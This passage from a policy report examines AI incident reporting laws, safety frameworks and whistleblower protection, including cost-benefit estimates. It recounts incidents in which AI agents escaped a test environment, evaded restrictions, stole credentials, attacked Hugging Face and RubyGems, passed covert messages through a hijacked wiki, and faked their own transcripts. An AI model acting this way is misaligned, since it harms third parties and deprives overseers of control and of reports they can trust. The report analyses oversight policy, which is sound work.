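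The pattern is much easier to see in hindsight, and the on-call staff were presumably handling other alerts. But connecting separate events is the main reason to keep a log. OpenAI is now writing rules that require staff to escalate certain behaviour, such as an attempt to get round a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents. It is also deciding who has the authority to pause a run. With those rules in place, the June alert would probably have gone to somebody senior whatever the on-call staff thought of it.

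A log also has to be detailed enough to support an investigation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a record of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. The company used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from this record in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. It had to run an open-weight model on its own computers instead, and it now advises others to have one ready before an incident.

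### What aviation and hospitals have learned

NASA has run the US Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in accounts of mistakes and close calls. The reports go to NASA because it has no power to punish the people who file them, and it removes names and other identifying details before sharing anything with the FAA. A pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days can normally avoid a fine or a suspended licence. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Analysts read the reports for hazards and send out alerts about the urgent ones.

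The system has received more than two million reports, so its design clearly gets people to report. The number of accidents it has prevented is much harder to estimate, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades.

The FAA also runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that FAA systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of those reports and added details to another 7%, which is a reason to collect reports from more than one group.

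In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospital reporting systems captured only 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients, partly because staff did not consider many of them reportable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also found that voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

More reporting would not necessarily have helped. Stavropoulou and colleagues (2015) found 43 studies of hospital reporting systems in a systematic review for the Milbank Quarterly. Eight compared reporting with other ways of finding errors, such as reviewing patients' records, and gave no strong evidence that reporting was better. The other 35 examined what the systems achieved. Some hospitals had changed a procedure or a piece of equipment after a report, but the studies gave little evidence that patients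 did better or that managers changed the conditions that had led to the errors.

Carl Macrae argued in BMJ Quality & Safety in 2016 that health services had copied aviation's practice of collecting incident reports but neglected the investigations that made those reports useful. They encouraged staff to report everything and treated a high number of reports as a sign of a healthy culture, which left them with more reports than anyone could act on. In his view, an organisation should use reports to find the few surprising events that deserve a proper inquiry.

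Misbehaviour by AI agents resembles medical error more than a bird strike, because it takes judgment to classify. Everyone agrees that a bird hit the plane when it leaves a dent, but when an agent leaves a note for another agent, somebody has to decide whether the note is dangerous or only untidy. AI developers should therefore expect problems like those hospitals have with incident reporting, unless they put as much effort into triage and investigation as into collecting reports.

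### Confidential reports to an authority

Three sets of rules now cover frontier developers' incidents:

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, with the same definition | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | "Without undue delay" |

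The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, defines "undue delay" in days. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, companies have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Illinois has a law with the same definition as California's and New York's. The US has no equivalent federal law, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the Trump administration's framework for frontier models has no process for public incident reporting.

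These deadlines start only when somebody recognises an incident. If OpenAI had treated its discoveries of 5 July as reportable, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 8 July, the EU code's five days on 10 July and California's 15 days on 20 July. The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. The two shorter deadlines would therefore have got a report to an official before the break-in, although the official probably could not have done much with it in a day or two. In fact, OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July and went public the next day, sooner than any of the three deadlines would have required. The slow part was recognising what had happened, and a shorter deadline would not have sped that up.

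### Why the break-in may not have been reportable

It is unclear whether American law required OpenAI to report the break-in. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine the three states' shared definition in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the financial damage was limited.

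The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Every part of this has to be true, and lawyers could argue about each:

- *Deception.* The agents got round OpenAI's restrictions and used stolen answers, but they may simply have tried every available route. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden anything. It later emerged that some had faked their own transcripts, which makes this part easier to prove.
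- *Outside a test designed to provoke it.* OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed environment and did not plan for an attack on a real company. This part is arguably true.
- *Increased catastrophic risk.* Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest to show. Agents that escape and attack a company in large numbers look like good evidence of greater risk, but the actual damage fell a long way short of the mass casualties that the law has in mind. Most improvements in a model's abilities also raise the risk somewhat.

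A developer may need a long investigation to settle these points, so it may not know whether it has to report an incident until it has done much of the work a report is supposed to prompt.

In European law, the problem is the definition of a serious incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that legislators wrote it for AI products with a specific use, then applied it to general-purpose models without adapting it. The only category that plausibly fits the break-in is serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches. The guidelines are not binding, but a company would be unwise to ignore them because only the Commission enforces these rules.

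The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market. OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the damage, but it released GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, on 9 July, after the incident had begun. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement probably brought the whole event under the Act, but a break-in by unreleased models alone might not be covered.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, but not an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. A European Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not reported the May incident (*EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). By October the AI Office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other firms, according to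 *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers still disagreed about how far the EU's AI Act reaches.

LawAI published both of these legal analyses and wants broader reporting duties, so it may be inclined to emphasise the gaps. However, Axios also concluded that the state laws do not cover what happened at Hugging Face. LawAI's proposed amendments for California would replace the disputed judgements with events that a developer can observe, such as a model getting round its controls, an autonomous cyberattack or the theft of unreleased model weights. Developers would have to report these events whether or not anyone was harmed.

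### Evidence that developers do not have to keep

Even when an incident must be reported, officials may receive very little information to study. Under the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer does not have to send a fuller account later, and LawAI finds nothing in the law that lets California's Office of Emergency Services demand one. More broadly, LaRoche (2026) notes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws do not specify what investigation should follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep.

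Arnold and Llerena want to know how strong the closed environment was, what instructions and incentives the agents had, which safeguards were off, when each warning arrived and how long the company took to act. To answer these questions, an investigator would need the agents' transcripts, the test settings, the record of alerts and decisions, and a copy of the model.

OpenAI kept much of this. On 5 July its staff preserved the compromised server's storage before rebuilding the server, and the rebuild cleared the message board. They also locked away copies of the research model in July. But these laws would have allowed a more careless or more worried company to delete everything. Fifteen states later demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Such a demand could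 not have recovered data that had already been overwritten.

LawAI recommends that developers keep evidence of an incident for five years. The cost of storage is unlikely to prevent this. The 40,000 transcripts in the earlier testing estimate would come to about 84 billion tokens, or roughly 340 gigabytes. At an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month, storing them for five years would cost about $400, and storing a thousand times as much text would cost about $400,000. Security is a bigger worry, because the files may contain working attacks and stolen passwords.

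California's reporting system also falls short at the last step, correction. Officials may share a report with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and some state agencies, but they cannot warn other developers who have the same weakness. In aviation, such warnings are a major purpose of incident reporting.

There seems to be no public count yet of the reports filed in 2026. The California Office of Emergency Services' first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to its page *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. In Europe, OpenAI is known to have filed at least two reports, one on Hugging Face and one on a German wiki. The California figure will be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean few incidents, a narrow definition or companies that did not notice incidents. Hospitals have had the same problem with their counts for years.

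### Public disclosure

Hugging Face closed the hole in its systems, replaced the stolen credentials and told the police. It then published its notice on 16 July and advised users to change their access tokens. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI might well have made this connection without the public notice, since it contacted Hugging Face about the credentials themselves, but the connection would have been much harder to make if either company had kept poor records.

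The first public account was incomplete. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) attributed the incident to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it said that it had never meant to release the second model, and that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. These corrections support publishing in stages, because a company that waits until it is sure of everything will leave other victims uninformed.

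Publishing an incident report also draws in investigators who would never see a confidential one. Arnold and Llerena note that academics, employees of rival companies and independent sceptics quickly began asking useful questions about the break-in. Wei and Heim point out that existing public databases of AI incidents, by contrast, depend mostly on volunteers and often lack the details needed to learn from an event.

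Voluntary disclosure fails when a company doesn't notice an incident or would rather not mention it. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, and The Next Web cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks. Nobody has shown any measurable harm, so none of the EU's reporting deadlines clearly applies. The Commission later confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on the incident, but would not say when.

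On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) also describes a new process for reporting safety problems inside the company. The framework is an improvement because it covers the kind of event that the laws miss. But it is voluntary, and OpenAI could drop it if rivals that don't publish such reports attract less criticism.

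### The costs, and designs that reduce them

Staff time is the easiest cost to estimate. Suppose a developer's log receives 2,000 entries a year, each takes 20 minutes to sort, and 100 of them need a 40-hour investigation. That work takes about 4,700 hours and costs $2.3 million a year at $500 an hour, the rate the testing estimate uses for specialists who cost $1 million a year. Confidential reports cost more per incident because lawyers have to check them. Ten reports at 200 hours each would cost $1 million, and if officials asked for another 2,000 hours of work on each of two reports, that would add $2 million. With a two-stage report, the developer sends a brief notice at once and a full account after the emergency, so the people who have to stop the incident don't spend the first day writing about it.

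The main problem with trivial reports is that they hide serious ones. If the log received 20,000 entries instead of 2,000 and the number of investigations stayed the same, the cost would rise to only $5.3 million, but each serious entry would be among ten times as many others. A short list of observable triggers would keep trivial reports out of the urgent channel, and developers could summarise everything else every few months. Arnold and Llerena suggest that regulators should be able to drop a type of event once people understand it well. LawAI's proposal would instead add near misses and anything else that a developer considers important to public safety. Near misses are often instructive, so excluding them would be a mistake, but the hospital evidence suggests that most should go into the summaries.

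Fear of blame affects individuals first. The on-call staff's decision to let the test continue in June looks bad now, but if OpenAI punished them for it, their successors would learn to escalate everything or to write less down. Aviation addresses this fear by protecting people who make honest mistakes and having someone other than the regulator receive the reports. A developer can do something similar on a small scale by keeping the people who investigate incidents separate from those who decide on pay and promotion.

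Companies similarly fear **legal exposure**. California's attorney general is reportedly investigating the Hugging Face attack, and a competitor might conclude that it is safer to say little. Under the EU code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests going further, with a safe harbour like aviation's that protects companies from sanctions over what they report. That protection should not stop Hugging Face from claiming compensation, or the victim would bear the cost of encouraging developers to report. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely both encourage learning and hold companies accountable, so separate channels may work better than one system that attempts both.

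A developer that has to report only what its own assessments find may also avoid exposure by doing fewer assessments. LawAI would therefore require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. This makes the law more burdensome, but without it the most careful companies would file the most reports and look the worst.

The last drawback is that a report may teach attackers about a weakness. OpenAI privately told the maker of the compromised server software about one flaw on 6 July, two days before agents began using other flaws to reach the internet. A full public account that day could have helped criminals attack the software's other users. The usual solution in cybersecurity is to tell the maker and anyone in immediate danger first, then publish the technical details once a fix is available. A confidential report to the government carries the same risk, though a smaller one, because government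 databases sometimes leak.

### Which of the three pass

A private log with firm triage rules is no-regret for a frontier developer. In the worked example, the log passed by only $1 million in the benign future, which is too small a margin to inspire much confidence, but preventing ordinary outages is a better reason to keep one. If a shared system goes down and idles a thousand researchers at $500 an hour, the company loses $500,000 an hour. A $2.3 million log pays for itself if it prevents about five hours of such downtime a year. The agents' activity in early July took down OpenAI's package server for roughly a day, and clumsy agents could cause a similar outage even if AI never becomes dangerous. Strict triggers also cause some false alarms. If these lead to 20 unnecessary pauses a year that each waste $100,000, the log has to prevent about nine hours of downtime, which still seems likely.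 The log would fail the test if nobody investigated its entries.

Confidential reports are low-regret if someone competent reads them. The practice would cost $7 million a year: $3 million for the developer and $4 million for a government unit of 20 people at $200,000 each. This estimate is pessimistic because one unit could serve every developer. In the benign future, most of that money is wasted. If the reports would reduce the $6 billion catastrophe in the worked example by 5%, they break even when the chance of catastrophe is about 2%. If officials were slow and the reduction was only 1%, the break-even chance would be about 10%. If officials filed the reports and did nothing, no probability would justify the expense. The present American duties are cheaper, but they require so little information about so few incidents that their benefit is probably small as well.

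Public disclosure is low-regret if the company publishes a short notice as soon as it has warned those in danger, and a technical account after the repairs. Publishing everything at once is not low-regret, because in some futures attackers would use the details before anyone could fix the flaw. Staged disclosure can still leave the company worse off, because it attracts lawsuits and bad press while its rivals learn from its mistakes. A rule requiring every frontier developer to disclose incidents this way would remove much of that disadvantage.

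## Published safety frameworks and regular reports to government

A safety framework is a document explaining what catastrophic risks a developer looks for in its models, which test results would worry it, and how it would respond. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets High and Critical thresholds, is one example. Twelve companies published frameworks after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since required the largest developers to have frameworks and report regularly to officials.

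### What a framework contains

According to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a complete framework has four parts:

- **Risk identification** covers the known dangers, a search for unknown ones, and an account of how each could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis** states the most risk the company will accept and ties it to measurements. For example, if a model scores above a set level on a test of weapons knowledge, the company must show that its safeguards block a set share of dangerous requests, or else pause.
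- **Risk treatment** describes the security that protects the model from theft, the safeguards against misuse, and the evidence that both work.
- **Governance** names the people who make the decisions and the people who check them.

Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored the twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

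| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for combining the best practices of all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median, so the difficulty of the subject only partly explains the low marks. No company scored above 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and most scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks. Many used phrases such as "may consider" when describing important steps like pausing development.

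The gap between companies is more informative than the absolute scores. The graders assessed documents, so a careful company that writes little down would score badly. The graders also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

### What developers must publish or file

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. With each new model, the developer must publish a short report that gives its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also:

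- publish a framework on ten topics, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators, protection of model weights and the company's own use of its models
- review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days along with the reason for it
- summarise their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators when they release a model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use

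The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires a more detailed framework. Illinois will require frameworks from 2028, with a yearly outside audit of whether the company followed the required procedures. The auditor does not have to judge whether the models are safe.

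Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company must give the European Commission's AI Office its framework and a detailed report on each model, and explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It has to publish only a summary, and only as far as this helps people assess or reduce the risk. Officials may therefore learn more in the EU than in California, and the public may learn less. A company that does not sign the code must show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

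### What a legal duty adds

California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. For those companies, the law adds three things.

SB 53 makes it harder for companies to weaken their safety commitments quietly. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened theirs without a clear justification. Under SB 53, a company can still weaken a commitment, but it has to announce the change and give a reason.

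The law also makes promises enforceable, though the penalty is small. The developer in the earlier delay estimate loses $6 million in profit for each day it holds back a model, so a $1 million fine equals its loss from a four-hour delay. The fine alone would not deter it from skipping a promised week-long test. A public lawsuit might, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as breaking a framework. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against it.

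The quarterly summaries are probably the most valuable addition. A report issued with a public release gives no warning about a model that the company uses only internally, like the main one in the Hugging Face break-in. However, the summaries have to cover only the assessments a company carries out, so they will contain little if it does few.

### How many hours it takes

The best cost figures come from the abandoned federal rule that Winter and Bullock described as an email every few months. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies email it every quarter if they planned, within the next six months, to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquire a very large computing cluster. The bureau would then have sent each company detailed questions about its models and security (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would have had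 30 days to answer, 14 to correct an incomplete answer and seven to answer follow-up questions.

The bureau estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies, and that between zero and 15 companies were large enough to be covered. It gave no figure for each company. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divided the total by 15 to get 333 hours per company. If only five companies had to report, the same total would be 1,000 hours each.

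Three industry groups, the US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, told the bureau that 5,000 hours was much too low. Their members had an interest in saying so, but some also knew the work. Rinehart sought another estimate by asking three chatbots to play a compliance officer. Their estimates for the first year were 280 hours from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude. The highest figure in dollars came from Peko Wan, co-chief executive of Pundi X, which helps shops accept cryptocurrency. She said in PYMNTS's *Proposed Commerce Dept AI Rule Could Hike Costs for Small Businesses* that companies might spend $570,000 to $815,500 a year on staff.

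The table converts hours to dollars at $500 an hour, the rate used earlier for AI specialists, and compares the result with the $500 million in revenue at which SB 53's stricter duties begin.

| Estimate | Hours per company | Cost per year | Share of $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 280 | $140,000 | 0.03% |
| Official total, 15 companies | 333 | $167,000 | 0.03% |
| Grok | 380 | $190,000 | 0.04% |
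| Official total, five companies | 1,000 | $500,000 | 0.10% |
| Claude | 1,140 | $570,000 | 0.11% |
| Wan, highest figure | – | $815,500 | 0.16% |

None of these figures was measured. Rinehart concludes that official estimates tend to be too low, but for this rule one chatbot's estimate was below the official figure and another's was only slightly above it. The chatbots had no records of companies doing the work, and Wan's company would almost certainly not have had to report. The hourly rate is also deliberately high. At the $101 an hour that economists working for California assumed for lawyers, 333 hours would cost only about $34,000.

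There is also good reason to distrust the official estimate of 5,000 hours. In GAO's *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018), the federal audit office reviewed 200 of the government's largest requests for information from the public. For 76 of them, agencies had not converted the estimated hours into dollars, an omission that Rinehart also found in the Commerce proposal. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. When agencies lacked data, they relied on their staff's judgement. They had consulted the public beyond the official notices on 113 of the requests, but only six of those consultations clearly dealt with the estimated hours. The audit did not cover the Commerce Department, and it found both overestimates and underestimates, so it does not show that 5,000 hours was too low.

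Even if the official estimate were ten times too low, the burden on a large developer would be small. It would be about 3,300 hours for each of the 15 companies, or $1.7 million, which is about 0.3 per cent of $500 million.

SB 53 requires different documents, so its cost needs a separate guess. If a developer releases five models a year and spends 250 extra hours on each model's report, 100 on each quarterly summary and 350 on the framework, the total is 2,000 hours, or $1 million, a year. The real figure may be lower, because a developer can meet the reporting requirement in the system card it already publishes. Delay is a greater financial risk than the paperwork itself. The law imposes no waiting period, but if lawyers held up a single release by one day to finish the documents, the developer would lose six times the annual cost of compliance in profit.

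### Why the same duty could overwhelm a small company

Much of the work is the same whatever a company's size. Somebody has to read the rule, answer the questions and get a lawyer to check the answers. Wan's highest figure would therefore take very different shares of different companies' revenue:

| Annual revenue | Share taken by $815,500 |
|---|---|
| $5 million | 16% |
| $47 million, the most a small business could earn under the size limit in the Commerce proposal | 1.7% |
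| $500 million | 0.16% |
| $36.5 billion, the developer in the delay estimate | 0.002% |

Even the official figure of 333 hours is about a sixth of one employee's working year, which is a lot for a company of ten people. Efrain Ruh of the software company Digitate told PYMNTS that small and medium-sized companies could not afford a dedicated team for such reports.

The Commerce Department answered that small companies cannot afford the computing power that would bring them under the rule. Omaar (2024) objected in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that a computing threshold could still burden open-source projects and might miss highly capable models that need less computing power. SB 53 addresses the burden by requiring only the short report from developers below the revenue line. Its definition also depends on how much computing power the developer itself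 has used or intends to use, so a start-up that adapts somebody else's large model is probably exempt.

A weakness of the revenue threshold is that SB 53 would not require a framework from a company that raised billions of dollars from investors and trained an extremely capable model but sold almost nothing. Such a company could easily afford to write one, and officials would badly want to read it.

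### What the information is worth

The main benefit of a published safety framework is that people will know more when they face a bigger decision. The framework makes a model safer only if somebody acts on it. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) base their case for documentation rules on this benefit. They distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient limits what companies can sell, whereas requiring a nutrition label mainly makes them tell people what is in the food. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they consider it a reason to adopt documentation rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

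Companies may well not supply the evidence voluntarily. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write about dangers in documents that a court might later see. These examples make it plausible that companies have an incentive to hide problems, but they don't show how much companies hide. A rule requiring documentation might not remove that incentive, since a nervous company could write a framework that commits it to fewer assessments.

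*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, makes a similar case for SB 53. Governments risk locking in rules that don't work if they act too early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by letting companies design their own precautions and giving officials the evidence to check them. The report lists what California still lacks, including stronger independent evaluation and enough information about serious incidents. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a free-market think tank usually wary of regulation, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

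The worked example gives a rough idea of what the reports are worth. Compared with doing nothing, the long pause loses $995 million in the benign future and gains $4 billion in the catastrophic one. If these are the only two futures, the pause is worth imposing when the chance of catastrophe is above about 20%. Suppose officials who must later decide on the pause think the chance is lower and so plan to do nothing. If a catastrophe is coming and the companies' reports have a one in ten chance of revealing it in time, the reports are worth $400 million on average in that future. They cost $9 million a year if five companies spend $1 million each and the government spends $4 million on staff to read them. They therefore break even when the chance of catastrophe is about 2%, or about 11% if they have only a one in fifty chance of revealing the danger.

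Reports can also pay off in the benign future. If officials are about to impose an unnecessary pause, evidence that changes their minds saves $995 million. The reports would cover their cost if they had about a one in a hundred chance of doing this. But an alarming and misleading test result could just as easily persuade officials to impose a pause they would otherwise have avoided, so this benefit is not certain enough for the strict no-regret test.

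Casper and colleagues anticipate the objection that reports will lead to heavier regulation, and reply that any such rules would result from evidence that had persuaded policymakers. This is a good answer as long as officials can tell strong evidence from weak, which is one reason to include the cost of competent readers in the cost of reporting.

### Vaguer promises and other side effects

A company that faces a penalty for breaking its framework has a reason to make weaker, vaguer promises. It could replace "We will pause if the model passes this test" with "we may consider further measures". SB 53 does little to prevent this, because it lists the topics a framework must cover without setting a minimum standard for any of them. Stelling and colleagues found weakened commitments in 2025, but the law took effect in 2026, so their study is not good evidence that the law has had this effect.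 Grading the current frameworks on the same 65 criteria would be an easy way to find out.

The damage could be large if a company changed its conduct as well as its wording. In the worked example, testing improves the catastrophic future by $1.48 billion, so a 5% chance that the law led a developer to abandon testing would have an expected cost of $74 million in that future. Reports with a one in fifty chance of revealing the danger would be worth only slightly more, at $80 million. Developers seem unlikely to abandon testing, because they have other reasons to do it, but the risk is why a legal minimum for the content of a framework would be useful.

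Staff may learn to produce documents that satisfy a regulator but contain little useful information. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, objects that developers write most of the disclosures themselves, and says that their risk reports underestimate threats and leave out important incidents. An audit like the one Illinois will require can catch a company that ignores its own procedures, but a company with weak procedures could pass by following them. The 2,000 hours a year also amount to roughly one full-time job, which may take a safety researcher away from research.

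Publishing safety frameworks and reporting to government could expose sensitive information. Under SB 53, a company can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The quarterly summaries are exempt from California's public records law. These protections look adequate for published documents, but the confidential files are a bigger worry because a single government office would hold descriptions of several leading developers' weaknesses. The Commerce Department called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to store it.

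**Conflicting state rules.** A company could waste a lot of effort if every state required a different framework, but so far this has hardly happened. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as nearly identical in their definitions and requirements, and reports that OpenAI supports them as the basis of a national standard. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they are based. If another 20 states each added 200 hours of work, the cost would be $2 million a year, still small for a large developer. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) leaves open the possibility that the federal government could challenge or override the state laws, in which case companies might have prepared for rules that no longer applied.

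### Are weak rules worth having?

Some of the people most worried about AI expect little from published frameworks. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, MichaelDickens (2026) calls for an international ban on superintelligent AI until somebody can show that it is safe. He considers mandatory publication "only a minor win" because most frontier developers already publish frameworks, the frameworks could not prevent extinction, and companies will drop them when they become inconvenient. He also worries that campaigning for weak rules takes time away from stronger ones, and that politicians may feel they have already dealt with the problem, which is the single action bias that Preston and colleagues feared in climate policy. He still supports the weak rules, though he found only inconclusive research on whether small requests lead to larger ones.

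California has remained interested in AI safety rules so far. On 18 November 2026, less than a year after SB 53 took effect, its governor published recommendations for much stronger rules. Under the proposals described in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order an emergency shutdown and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

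The legislature would have to turn most of these recommendations into law. They provide only weak evidence that SB 53's reports informed later policy. The governor's office mentions dozens of incidents in which models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems, and the best known of these became public through the companies' own announcements.

State standards would address the problem of vague promises, because companies could no longer choose their own minimums. But the standards would limit what developers may do, so Casper and colleagues' argument for documentation rules does not automatically apply to them. The governor's office says the standards should apply to "all AI companies". If that includes companies far below SB 53's thresholds, the cost to small firms becomes a serious objection again.

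### The verdict by size of company

Requiring developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety framework and report regularly to government is low-regret. In the benign future, this may waste about $1 million a year per company, plus the cost of the officials who read the reports. In the catastrophic future, it could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars if those officials find a problem and act on it. The requirement falls just short of no-regret because the reports aren't guaranteed to prevent an unnecessary rule in the benign future.

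The short report that SB 53 requires from smaller frontier developers is no-regret. Customers need to know what a model is for and what they are not allowed to do with it, and a company can write this down in a day or two.

The full duty is not low-regret for a small company whose models are well behind the frontier. Such a company might spend a sixth of its revenue describing a model less capable than ones officials already know about. But if a small company has one of the world's most capable models, its reports would be as informative as a large developer's. The government could require the full set of documents from that company and pay for them. Even at Wan's highest figure, this would cost about $4 million a year for five such companies.

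## Whistleblower protection and internal reporting channels

A safety framework or quarterly report contains only what the company chose to include. Employees may know what the company left out, but they can lose their jobs or shares for speaking up. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the law had offered him little help.

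Legal protection and internal reporting channels could make it safer for employees to raise concerns. Legal protection lets employees sue a company that punishes them for certain reports. An internal channel lets them raise a concern within the company, often anonymously. A company can set up a channel without any law, and legal protection can also cover employees who never use one.

### How a protected disclosure works

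Suppose a safety tester at a large Californian developer finds that a new model can switch off the software that monitors it, and that her colleagues are still using the model. SB 53, the state law that also requires safety frameworks, gives her three routes:

- She can tell a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate.
- She can use the anonymous process that every large frontier developer must provide. The company has to update her every month on its investigation. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out anyone she has accused.
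- She can go straight to the state attorney general or a federal authority, without trying the company first.

To be protected, a whistleblower needs only reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. She keeps the protection even if she turns out to be wrong.

The protection matters only if the company retaliates. If it fires an employee who reported a concern, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. Under the text the California Legislature passed, the company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway. A court can issue a temporary order against the company while the case continues and make it pay her legal fees if she wins.

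### Who is left out of SB 53

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can safely report a violation of the law, such as a company breaking its own framework or misleading the public about its risks. But only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" can safely report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. The courts may have to decide whether that phrase covers everyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team.

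The danger must also meet the law's usual threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee who expects 40 deaths does not qualify, and one who cannot estimate the number cannot be sure of qualifying.

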